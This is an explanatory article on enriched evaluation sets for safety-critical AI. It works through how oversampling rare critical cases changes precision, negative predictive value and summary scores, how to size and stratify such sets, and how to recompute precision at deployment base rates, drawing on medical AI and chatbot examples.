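# Enriched evaluation sets for safety-critical AI: how oversampling critical cases changes precision, recall and the clinical meaning of scores

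## What an enriched evaluation set is and why evaluators build one

An enriched evaluation set is a test set in which some kinds of case are deliberately more frequent than in real use. In a natural sample, by contrast, each kind of case appears about as often as it does in real use. Evaluators enrich because critical cases, where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, tend to be rare, such as a few cancers among thousands of scans or a few people in crisis among a chatbot's many users. Enrichment gives evaluators enough of these cases to measure how often the system misses one. But it also changes what several reported scores mean, and a score can sometimes differ from its value in real use by a factor of ten.

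### One detector, two groups of patients

Autoimmune gastritis is a fairly rare stomach disease that looks much like ordinary gastritis through an endoscope. Chen and colleagues trained an AI detector for it on about 20,000 images from six Chinese hospitals, then benchmarked it on 90 images, 30% of which showed the disease. *Artificial intelligence for a rare disease*, an editorial in the same issue of *Endoscopy* (2024), discusses how a doctor should interpret an alert from such a tool when only about 1% of patients have the disease. It assumes a tool that flags 90% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it.

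Suppose an evaluator tests that tool on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and a clinic then uses it on 10,000 patients, 1% of whom are sick.

| | Test set: sick | Test set: healthy | Clinic: sick | Clinic: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 90 | 10 | 8,910 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |

A two-by-two table sorts a group of patients by whether they were flagged and whether they were sick. Flagged patients are true positives if sick and false positives if healthy, while unflagged patients are false negatives if sick and true negatives if healthy. The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

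| Measure (medical name) | Definition | Test set | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | sick ÷ all patients | 50% | 1% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | flagged sick ÷ all sick | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | unflagged healthy ÷ all healthy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | flagged sick ÷ all flagged | 90% | 8.3% |
| Negative predictive value | unflagged healthy ÷ all unflagged | 90% | 99.9% |

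Recall is calculated only from the sick patients and specificity only from the healthy ones, so neither depends on the ratio of sick to healthy patients in the test set. Precision and negative predictive value do depend on that ratio, which the evaluator set by choosing 100 of each. In the clinic there are 99 healthy patients for each sick one, and because the detector flags a tenth of the healthy patients, it raises eleven false alarms for every true one. The editorial's figure of nine extra biopsies for each case found is slightly too low. Negative predictive value is higher in the clinic, where about one unflagged patient in 890 is sick, compared with one in ten in the test set. The enriched set therefore makes the detector's negative results look much less reliable than they are in the clinic.

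The effect does not depend on these round numbers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a methods guide for biomedical research, gives the example of a detector with 68% recall and 96% specificity, tested on 100 positive cases. Increasing the number of negative cases from 100 to 1,900 raises the number of false alarms from 4 to 76 and lowers precision from 94.4% to 47.2%. Modest enrichment can also raise precision. In *ASD-FEAT* (2026), a study on predicting autism from infant videos, about 7.5% of the children in the full cohort had autism, compared with roughly 3.2% in the US population. A single-session screening test had a precision of about 26% in that cohort, and the study's estimate for the general population is 12–13%.

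This example holds recall and specificity at 90% by assumption. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for testing AI on prostate biopsies, describes them as intrinsic properties of a test, which prevalence does not affect. That is arithmetically correct, but both can still shift if the sick or healthy people in the test set differ in kind from those in the clinic (the spectrum effect).

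### Why a natural sample runs short

Evaluators can avoid the trouble caused by choosing the mixture if they test on a random sample of the clinic's patients. This works well for common conditions, but a sample may include too few patients with a rare condition to measure recall precisely. At a 1% base rate, a random sample of 500 patients will contain about five sick ones. If the detector flags four of the five, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 96%, a range that includes both dangerous and excellent products.

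The standard calculation of how many cases an evaluator needs is a formula by Buderer, which Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, turn into a chart for practical use:

$$n = \frac{z^2 \, R\,(1-R)}{L^2 \, p}$$

Here $R$ is the recall the evaluator expects, $L$ is the margin of error on either side, $p$ is the base rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. Without $p$, the formula gives the number of positive cases needed. For an expected recall of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138. Dividing by $p$ gives the number of randomly chosen patients expected to include 138 sick ones, which is about 13,800 at a base rate of 1% and 138,000 at 0.1%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples all of these numbers.

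The formula for specificity has $1-p$ where the one for recall has $p$, so at a 1% base rate about 140 random patients are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% with the same margin of error. A natural sample of 13,800 therefore contains roughly a hundred times as many healthy patients as the evaluator needs, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each of them, perhaps with a biopsy or an expert reading. An enriched set of 138 sick and 138 healthy patients gives the same margin of error for both measures with only 276 cases. Researchers do not always calculate the sample size beforehand. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic studies in leading ophthalmology journals, of which one reported a sample-size calculation.

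Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in a laboratory study that did not involve AI, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*. They evaluated a machine that tests one swab for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria. They collected 1,482 usable swabs from patients with symptoms at three US sites over a winter season, and measured how often the machine agreed with an established test. By the formula, that is enough swabs for any target that 10% of patients carry, but most of the 22 are much rarer. Twelve targets met all the criteria set in advance. For seven more, the machine found at least 90% of the positives, but there were so few positives that the lower end of the confidence interval fell below 80%. The last three did not appear in any swab, so the study could not measure how well the machine detects them.

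Critical cases can be even rarer in conversations with language models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To collect 138 such messages at random, an evaluator would have to read about 1.4 million. An automated filter could do the first pass, but it would have the same problem as the gastritis detector. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test with 99% recall and 99% specificity would produce 99 true flags and 9,999 false ones. The company says this is why it also tests its models on difficult, high-risk scenarios before release, rather than relying only on measurements of real use.

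The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images. When a disease is very rare, a field test may be impractical because it would have to enroll an excessive number of patients, so the guidance allows a retrospective collection with extra diseased cases as a possible substitute. It also warns that doctors who see many more cancers than usual will probably read the images differently. Because these studies usually measure doctors working with the software, enrichment can change the doctors' performance as well as the statistics.

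### Five ways to enrich

Evaluators can find the extra cases for an enriched set in different ways, and the method they use strongly affects which scores are wrong.

The simplest way to enrich an evaluation set is to select by known outcome, taking more of the patients who turned out to be sick. Tai and colleagues did this when their winter sample ran short. They added 240 frozen swabs, most of them chosen because an earlier test had found one of the rare targets. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It distorts the base rate, and therefore precision and negative predictive value.

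An evaluator can also enrich a set with a risk rule, which selects cases by something known before the diagnosis, such as age over 75, chest pain, or certain words in a message. This is close to the FDA's "selective sampling from cohorts" within the population a device is meant for. A risk rule distorts the base rate less than selection by outcome does, but it also changes the healthy group. Healthy 80-year-olds with chest pain are presumably harder to identify as healthy than healthy people in general, so specificity will tend to drop.

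The FDA calls a set selected for difficulty a stress test. It contains more challenging findings than doctors see in routine practice, though still within the device's intended use. The agency's example is a set with extra small polyps for testing a detector that should find polyps of all sizes. Mulliqi and colleagues include 146 slides of unusual tissue types from a Swedish hospital, many of which pathologists find hard to diagnose. Selecting for difficulty distorts recall and specificity, usually downward, even if the set has the right base rate.

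Enrichment by the system's own output means choosing cases according to how the system handled them. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies the model), OpenAI describes such a set, its Production Benchmarks, built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The FDA advises against choosing cases by the device's performance, but it wants an estimate of how well a device works, while OpenAI wanted a test that left room for improvement because its older ones had become too easy. As an estimate, a set like this is badly skewed. It understates the performance of the model whose failures supplied the cases and overstates the improvement of later models, because a model that fails a case once may pass it on a second try. An evaluator who checks only the cases the system flagged is also selecting by output. Precision can still be estimated correctly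 from such a set, but recall cannot be computed because the set contains no missed cases.

Finally, the evaluator can create new cases. Four targets were too scarce even among the frozen swabs, so Tai and colleagues made 50 positives for each by adding the microbe to negative specimens. Of each 50, they made 30 at twice the lowest concentration that the machine reliably detects, 10 at five times and 10 at a hundred times. Any working machine would probably detect the last group, so including more of those would have raised the score. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an invented patient message, which the writer can make as obvious or subtle as they like. Invented cases distort the case mix (severity, difficulty and type of patient), and nobody can correct for this afterwards because the cases have no frequency in any real population.

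Many sets mix several of these. The swab study is a good model because the team analyzed the winter, frozen and manufactured specimens separately. When the winter sample left a target unconfirmed, the team did not upgrade it based on good results from the other two.

### Oversampling in training is a different practice

Developers also use "oversampling" to mean showing a model rare cases more often during training. Both practices compensate for the rarity of those cases, but oversampling in training changes the model, whereas enriching a test set changes only the cases used to evaluate it.

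RARE25 is a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, so doctors check these patients regularly. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers gave the teams 2,937 training images without visible cancer or its precursors and 158 with them. At least six of the eleven teams then rebalanced the data by showing their models the positive images more often. A model trained this way tends to give probabilities that are too high for the clinic, because cancer is rarer there than in its training data. The winning team corrected for this by adjusting its model's outputs to the expected ratio of one cancer image to 100 normal ones.

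The organizers kept the test images hidden. An older public set for the same disease had 100 normal and 100 cancerous images. The hidden set had 23,176 normal and 3,232 cancerous images, or about one positive in eight. This was still enriched compared with real use, so the organizers also scored every entry on versions resampled to the 1:100 ratio. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the cancers, the winning model had a precision of 32% on the full hidden set and 3.5% at 1:100, where no team got above 4%.

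Oversampling for training also affects the test set when developers oversample before splitting their data. Copies of the same image can then land in both the training and test sets, and the test set inherits a base rate chosen for training. One of the RARE25 teams guarded against this overlap by taking the split into account when oversampling. Readers told only that a study used "a balanced dataset" cannot tell which part was balanced, and so cannot interpret its precision.

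## Choosing the cases: what to oversample, how many, and what to record

Building an enriched set takes six steps: naming the decision and the harm, defining the source population, dividing it into strata, setting the number of cases for each stratum, drawing them at random, and logging every exclusion. The log matters because evaluators can redo the arithmetic at any time but usually can't recover a case that someone dropped without a note.

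### From the decision to the draw

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads the record of each emergency-department visit and alerts a senior doctor if the patient may have a heart attack, a stroke, sepsis or another condition in which hours matter. The worst harm comes to a patient with one of these conditions who triggers no alert. False alerts do harm more slowly, because doctors who get too many stop responding. So the evaluator should oversample the time-critical visits but must also measure false alerts accurately. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends that diagnostic studies specify the target condition and its alternatives, the care setting, the intended population, and whether the system replaces a clinician, sorts patients or acts as a second reader.

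The source population should be every case the system would be used on, which often differs from the available records. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models diagnose patients from the information available at admission, using 154,834 emergency visits at one US hospital, all of which ended in admission. That restriction suits its question, and its datasheet warns against using the set to study who should be admitted. The set would be the wrong source for the alert software because it leaves out patients with heart attacks whom doctors mistakenly sent home.

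Each case in the source population should belong to exactly one stratum, a group that the evaluator samples at its own rate. For the alert software, a year of visits might divide like this:

| Stratum | Visits in the year | Cases drawn | Sampling fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical condition | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| Chest pain, breathlessness or confusion, but no time-critical condition | 9,400 | 470 | 5% |
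| All other visits | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

The test set has 1,670 cases, 12% of them positive, compared with 1% in the department. The evaluator lists the visits in each stratum and selects from them with a random number generator. A doctor choosing 200 positive cases by hand, such as heart attacks and strokes, would probably include too many textbook examples.

Some benchmarks have strata but no source population. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests language models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories, and 901 of them have "critical" or "high" severity. Equal numbers make the ten category scores about equally reliable. But an overall average gives drug interactions and illegal organ harvesting the same weight, and no real chatbot would get equal numbers of queries about them.

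### How many positive cases

In an enriched set the evaluator fixes the number of positives, so the base rate drops out of the sample-size formula that Malhotra and Indrayan use, leaving $n = z^2R(1-R)/L^2$. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which becomes too optimistic when recall is close to 100% and there are few misses. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a set of recommendations for evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, includes a table of larger sample sizes, which are consistent with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval calculated from the binomial distribution.

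| Expected recall | Margin either side | Simple formula | G6PD table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 264 |
| 80% | 3 points | 683 | 715 |
| 90% | 5 points | 138 | 158 |
| 90% | 3 points | 384 | 417 |
| 95% | 5 points | 73 | 94 |
| 95% | 3 points | 203 | 238 |

The 200 positives in the emergency-department example would give a 95% interval of 85% to 94% if the software caught 180 of them.

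Safety requirements usually concern the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose a hospital requires evidence that recall is at least 90%, and the developer expects 95%. The simple formula gives 73 positives, but the exact interval extends further below the estimate than above it, so bringing the lower end to 90% takes about 140 positives with no more than seven misses. Even with that many positives, a system whose true recall is 95% will miss more than seven about 40% of the time.

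The formula also needs a guess at the recall, and the guess may be wrong. If the evaluator plans for 90% but the true recall is 80%, 138 positives give a margin of nearly 7 points instead of 5. Evaluators can allow for this by planning for the lowest plausible recall. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) describes a more formal method, in which the evaluator assigns probabilities to different values of recall, specificity and base rate, then picks the smallest sample with, say, a 90% chance of giving a narrow enough interval. Uncertainty about the base rate is mostly a problem for natural samples. If the disease is half as common as expected, a random sample of 13,800 patients contains about 69 sick people instead of 138, whereas someone building an enriched set can still reach 138 by searching more records.

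### When the system misses nothing

If the system catches every positive case, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The usual substitute is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit for the miss rate at about $3/n$ when there are no misses in $n$ positive cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors reading reports of surgery with no complications.

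If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The limit is the value of $q$ for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ for small $q$, $q \approx 3/n$. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for $n$ above 30. At $n = 30$ the rule gives 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

So a system that catches all 50 emergencies in a test could still miss 6% of emergencies in general, and it would have to catch 300 out of 300 to support the claim that it misses fewer than 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, points out that the rule also works within subgroups. If only 30 of those 300 emergencies are strokes, the upper limit on the miss rate for strokes is 10%. In a benchmark with 110 items per category, a category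 with no errors has a limit of 2.7%. These limits assume that the cases are independent random draws, and ten rewordings of one patient's message give much less information than messages from ten patients.

### A random sample with 14 critical cases

Li and colleagues used an unenriched sample to test how well systems detect time-critical conditions. They chose six (heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, a clot in the lung, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding) and checked how often each system named one when the hospital had recorded it. They report that Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, raised 46 alerts in 200 random visits, and that 14 of those visits had a recorded critical diagnosis. They put the model's recall at 85%, and the precision of the general-purpose models at 25–28%.

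Li and colleagues don't report the number of correct alerts, but 12 fits best, giving a recall of 85.7% (12 of 14) and a precision of 26.1% (12 of 46). The exact 95% interval for recall runs from 57% to 98%, and a single visit changes recall by seven points. A clinician who diagnosed from the same kind of record had a recall of 78%, well inside that interval, so 14 cases are too few to tell whether the model finds more emergencies than the clinician. The evidence on false alarms is a little stronger. The clinician's precision was 44%, above the model's interval of about 14% to 41%, though the clinician's figure has its own margin of error. Li and colleagues call the comparisons only indicative because they scored the clinician and two of the models on subsamples.

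The set could have supported a much better estimate of recall. Its test portion has 6,975 visits, about 490 of them with a critical diagnosis if the rate is 7%, as in the random sample. Scoring the model on 138 of those and 300 visits without a critical diagnosis would take a little over twice as many runs as the 200 random visits, and would cut the margin of error on recall to about 6 points.

### Rare findings and the 1% cut-off

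Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, had the same shortage on a much larger scale. They tested ten models on 12 sets of chest X-rays from six countries, scoring each model separately on each finding in each set. They kept the findings at their original frequencies and decided in advance to call a finding rare if its base rate, averaged over the sets that label it, is below 1%. By that rule, 10 of 52 findings are rare. The base rate is below 1% in 32 of 166 combinations of finding and set.

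Nine of those 32 combinations have between 3 and 21 positive images. The main score is specificity at the threshold where a model detects 95% of the positives. With only three positives, the model has to detect all three, so the positive image with the lowest score determines the threshold and therefore the specificity.

But a percentage is a poor guide to which scores are unstable. By the count in the appendix, 20 of the 32 have at least 138 positives, and one of them, chronic bronchitis in a Chinese hospital's set of 161,000 images, has 1,514. Lung lesions in CheXpert, a public US set, are above the cut-off at 1.2%, but the evaluated portion has only 403 images, so about five positives. A minimum number of positives would have been a better test of whether recall or a recall-based threshold is stable. The base rate matters for precision, because when a finding is very rare, precision at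 a high-recall threshold stays close to the base rate however many images there are.

### How many negative cases

For the negatives, the false-positive rate $F$ replaces recall in the formula. A margin of 5 points may be enough for recall, but it is far too wide for the false-positive rate when the base rate is low. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them sick, a system with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate raises 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, for a precision of 31%. Precision would be 30% if recall were really 85%, and 32% if recall were 95%. But precision would be 48% if the false-positive rate were really 1%, and 23% if it were 3%.

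Precision is more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate than to errors in recall, because it depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. An error of one percentage point barely changes a recall of 90%, but it is half of a false-positive rate of 2%. With 99 healthy patients for every sick one, each point of error in the false-positive rate adds or removes 99 false alerts per 100 sick patients.

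The next table shows how accurately precision can be estimated from different numbers of negatives, for a system that flags 2% of them. Recall is fixed at 90% and the base rate at 1%.

| Negatives tested | False alerts seen | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Precision this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 0.4% to 5.7% | 14% to 69% |
| 750 | 15 | 1.1% to 3.3% | 22% to 45% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% to 2.6% | 26% to 37% |

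So the evaluator should set the margin as a fraction $r$ of the false-positive rate $F$, which makes the formula $n = z^2(1-F)/(r^2F)$. Measuring a 2% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 3,000 negatives, and a 0.5% rate takes about 12,000. Once a set has a couple of hundred positives, extra negatives usually improve the precision estimate more than extra positives do. Negatives also tend to be easier to find, though someone still has to confirm that they are negative.

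Some medical evaluations of language models have very few negative cases. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which compares an AI system called AMIE with primary care doctors in simulated consultations, includes only ten scenarios designed to describe patients with no new concerning diagnosis. The paper describes this number as too small for a statistically significant result. If a system raised no false alarms in ten such cases, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

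### Easy negatives and look-alikes

The type of negative case matters as much as the number. In *Artificial intelligence models using F-wave responses predict amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Martinez-Thompson, Mazurek and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, from the muscle's electrical response to a stimulated nerve. Their test set had 689 patients with ALS and 689 patients matched for age and sex whose full examination found nothing abnormal. They then tested the model at two thresholds on patients with conditions that doctors can mistake for ALS.

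| Group | Patients | Low threshold (0.12) | High threshold (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, correctly flagged | 689 | 90.6% | 73.6% |
| No abnormality, correctly cleared | 689 | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Trapped nerve root in the lower back, correctly cleared | 755 | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Trapped nerve root in the neck, correctly cleared | 193 | 78.2% | 93.8% |
| Peripheral neuropathy (damaged nerves, often in the limbs), correctly cleared | 14,574 | 52.5% | 85.8% |
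| Inclusion body myositis (a muscle-wasting disease), correctly cleared | 280 | 43.2% | 88.6% |

At the low threshold, specificity ranges from 43% to 87% depending on which patients are used as negatives. With 689 positives and 689 negatives, a base rate of 50%, precision is 87% when the negatives have no abnormality and would be about 66% if they had peripheral neuropathy.

Healthy young volunteers would probably have given an even higher specificity than the patients with no abnormality, who had all come to the clinic for a nerve test ordered by a doctor. Matching on age also kept the model from using age as a clue. The model takes age as an input, and in the training data the patients with ALS and related diseases had a median age of 64, compared with 51 for the controls.

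A test set whose negatives are all look-alikes has the opposite fault, since it makes the model seem less specific than it would be among everyone who takes the test. It is better to put look-alikes in their own stratum, as in the emergency-department example, and draw the other negatives at random. The evaluator can then report specificity for each group and combine the results using the sampling fractions. Look-alikes should be defined by symptoms or diagnoses. Choosing patients the system wrongly flagged would enrich the set using the system's own output, which the FDA advises against.

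### What to save

Anyone who later wants to convert the scores to real-world conditions will need records that the evaluator can easily keep during the draw but may not be able to reconstruct afterwards:

- the rule that defines the source population, with sites and dates, and the number of cases that met it
- the definition of each stratum and its size before sampling
- the number of cases drawn from each stratum, the sampling fraction, and the random seed
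- the selection rule, including whether it used the outcome, a risk factor, difficulty or the system's own output
- every exclusion, with its stratum, its reason and the stage at which it happened
- features that could affect difficulty, such as age, disease stage, the size of a lesion or the make of scanner
- earlier tests that used the same cases

The last two draw on guidance from the FDA, which also asks for a comparison between the test cases and the target population. The agency discourages repeated testing on the same cases because developers can unintentionally tune a system to them. If a company reuses cases, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a larger, growing database and limiting how often each one appears.

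Exclusions are the easiest of these to neglect. Li and colleagues used a language model to check whether the admission record contained evidence for each recorded diagnosis, and dropped the 34,045 visits (22%) where it found no evidence for any of them. They report this number and note in their datasheet that the filter biases the set toward conditions with visible evidence at admission. A similar filter changed which system did best on time-critical conditions. A small model that the team had trained on its own data caught 54% of all recorded critical diagnoses, fewer than the general-purpose models, but 85% of those with direct evidence at admission, more than any other system.

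Xu and colleagues list the reasons for excluding images from their five hospital collections, including corrupted files, duplicates and missing labels, but do not report how many images they excluded for each reason. In one German collection they also dropped findings that radiologists had graded as equivocal. Images with equivocal findings are probably harder than average, so leaving them out is likely to raise the scores.

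With the counts, a reader can at least work out the worst and best cases. Suppose the hospital draws 200 time-critical visits, excludes 10 for missing notes, and finds that the software catches 171 of the remaining 190, or 90%. Recall over all 200 would be 85.5% if the software missed all ten excluded visits and 90.5% if it caught them all.

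## Recalculating precision and summary scores at the deployment base rate

Once an evaluator has measured recall and the false-positive rate on an enriched set, simple arithmetic gives the precision to expect at any other base rate. Suppose a system meets $N$ cases, a share $b$ of them positive. With recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, it flags $NbR$ positives and $N(1-b)F$ negatives. Precision is the positives' share of those flags, and $N$ cancels out:

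$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

Counting the unflagged cases in the same way gives the negative predictive value:

$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{(1-b)(1-F)}{(1-b)(1-F) + b(1-R)}$$

Odds are often easier to work with. Dividing true flags by false flags gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a case is positive multiplied by $R/F$, the positive likelihood ratio. Changing the mix of positives and negatives changes the odds that a case is positive but not $R/F$.

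For a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the ratio is 45, and the formulas give these values:

| Base rate | Precision | False flags per true flag | Negative predictive value | Unflagged cases per missed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% | 0.02 | 90.7% | 11 |
| 10% | 83.3% | 0.2 | 98.9% | 89 |
| 5% | 70.3% | 0.4 | 99.5% | 187 |
| 2% | 47.9% | 1.1 | 99.8% | 481 |
| 1% | 31.3% | 2.2 | 99.90% | 971 |
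| 0.5% | 18.4% | 4.4 | 99.95% | 1,951 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 22 | 99.99% | 9,791 |

As the base rate falls, precision falls slowly at first and then almost proportionally. Precision is 50% when the odds of a positive case equal $F/R$, which for this detector is a base rate of about 2.2%.

A balanced set also understates differences in precision between systems. A second detector with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2% has a precision of 99.8% at a 50% base rate, only two percentage points higher than the first detector's. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision is 31%, compared with 4.3% for the first detector.

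The guide *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against taking predictive values directly from a study that oversamples people with the disease. Researchers do it anyway, and software makes it easy. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that default implementations take the prevalence from the study group, so the result appears to need no correction.

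These recalculations assume that recall and specificity are the same in the test set as in deployment. Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005) state this assumption when they derive the formulas in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*. The spectrum effect can make the assumption false, so the evaluator has to check it separately.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on real financial data. Their detector scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves that should mark an economic announcement, and official calendars show which detections were real. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates. Every date on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar had an announcement, and precision was 100%. A jobs report came out on 82% of the first Fridays of each month, and precision was 91%. An inflation release came out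 on only 10.5% of the dates in the third list, business days 6 to 16 of each month, and precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% for this third list, whereas averaging the precision of the first two would have predicted 95.5%.

That match looks slightly better than it should, because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on the third list itself. By their counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about 66% on the third list. An evaluator who had carried over the 90% would have predicted about 23%, which is still far closer to the observed figure than 95.5%.

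### RARE25: the same images at two base rates

The Barrett's esophagus competition RARE25 provides a check from medicine, because Jaspers and colleagues scored every entry on the same hidden images at two base rates. The full set, from 12 medical centers, has a base rate of 12.2%. They describe it as sampled to reflect how rare cancer is in routine checks, but they expect about one cancer image per 100 normal ones in practice. To get that ratio, they resampled the set 1,000 times, each time keeping all the normal images and drawing about 232 cancer images at random with replacement. They reported the median across the rounds.

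The main score was precision at 90% recall. The winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, scored 0.320 on the full set and 0.035 at a ratio of 1:100.

The formula predicts the second precision from the first. A precision of 0.320 means odds of 0.320 ÷ 0.680 = 0.471. The odds of a cancer image in the full set are 3,232 ÷ 23,176 = 0.139. Dividing 0.471 by 0.139 gives $R/F$ = 3.37, and since recall is 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.9 ÷ 3.37 = 26.7%. The model therefore flagged about 2,909 cancer images and 6,180 normal ones. At 1:100, the odds of a cancer image are 0.01, so the odds that a flag is right are 0.0337, for a precision of 0.033. The small difference from 0.035 may come from resetting the threshold in each round on only 232 cancers.

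So the model's precision fell by a factor of nine, although neither the model nor the kinds of images changed. It raised about two false alarms for each cancer it caught on the full set, and about 28 at 1:100.

By the odds formula, reaching 20% precision at 1:100 with 90% recall would require a false-positive rate of 0.9 × 0.01 × 4 = 3.6%, about a seventh of the winner's.

The formula can also separate the effect of the base rate from other causes of a disappointing result. AJLG_ETRI, a South Korean team, reported a precision of 25% at 90% recall when it tested its model on held-out parts of the training data. About 5.1% of those images showed cancer, which implies a false-positive rate of about 14%. At a base rate of 1:100, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 5.9%, but no team got above 4% in the final test. The base rate therefore explains the fall from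 25% to about 6%. The rest has another cause, perhaps the new hospitals in the test set or too much tuning on a few training cancers.

Each resampling round contains only 232 of the organizers' 3,232 cancers, so the spread between rounds shows how much scores would vary in a much smaller test. The spread also leaves out variation in the normal images, since every round uses all of them. IMSY came first on the main score in 60% of rounds and the University of Tokyo team, UT, in 30%, which probably overstates the doubt about which model is better at finding these cancers. Weighting the normal images more heavily, or using the formula, gives the 1:100 precision from all 3,232 cancers.

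### Which summary scores move

Researchers often report a single summary score instead of recall and the false-positive rate. Several of these scores depend on the base rate.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the system's flags and the reference labels.
- Cohen's kappa measures how far the flags agree with the labels beyond what chance would produce.
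- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

The table gives all five for the detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| Score | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

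Accuracy rises as the base rate falls because more of the cases are negatives, which the detector classifies more accurately than positives. At a 1% base rate, a system that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 99%, higher than the detector's. F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient fall because false flags come to outnumber true ones.

Some scores can change substantially with prevalence. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks. They compared scores on a balanced test set with scores on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy differed by as much as 0.41, F1 by 0.46 and the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.32. Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve stayed stable.

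The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on the base rate, as long as the mix of cases within the positive and negative groups stays the same. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it changes with the base rate, as precision does. A system that scores cases at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any set and an AUPRC roughly equal to the set's base rate.

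In the development phase of RARE25, where the base rate was around 1%, team sk reported an AUROC of 0.832, an AUPRC of 0.310 and a precision of 1.5% at 90% recall. On a full set without resampling, its AUROC was 0.820, but its AUPRC was 0.527 and its precision was 16.3%. Someone who compared only AUPRC and precision might think the model had improved a great deal.

A score that doesn't change with the base rate is easier to compare between test sets, but it can hide many false alarms. IMSY's model had a high AUROC of 0.920 on the full RARE25 set, and at 90% recall its balanced accuracy is about 82% at either base rate. Neither score shows that the model raises 28 false alarms per cancer.

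*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a guide to choosing metrics, includes a table of this trade-off. The table flags F1, the Matthews coefficient and average precision (a common way to compute AUPRC) as unsafe for comparing data sets, but does not flag them for heavy class imbalance. It flags balanced accuracy and AUROC for heavy class imbalance but not for comparing data sets, and it flags accuracy and weighted kappa for both.

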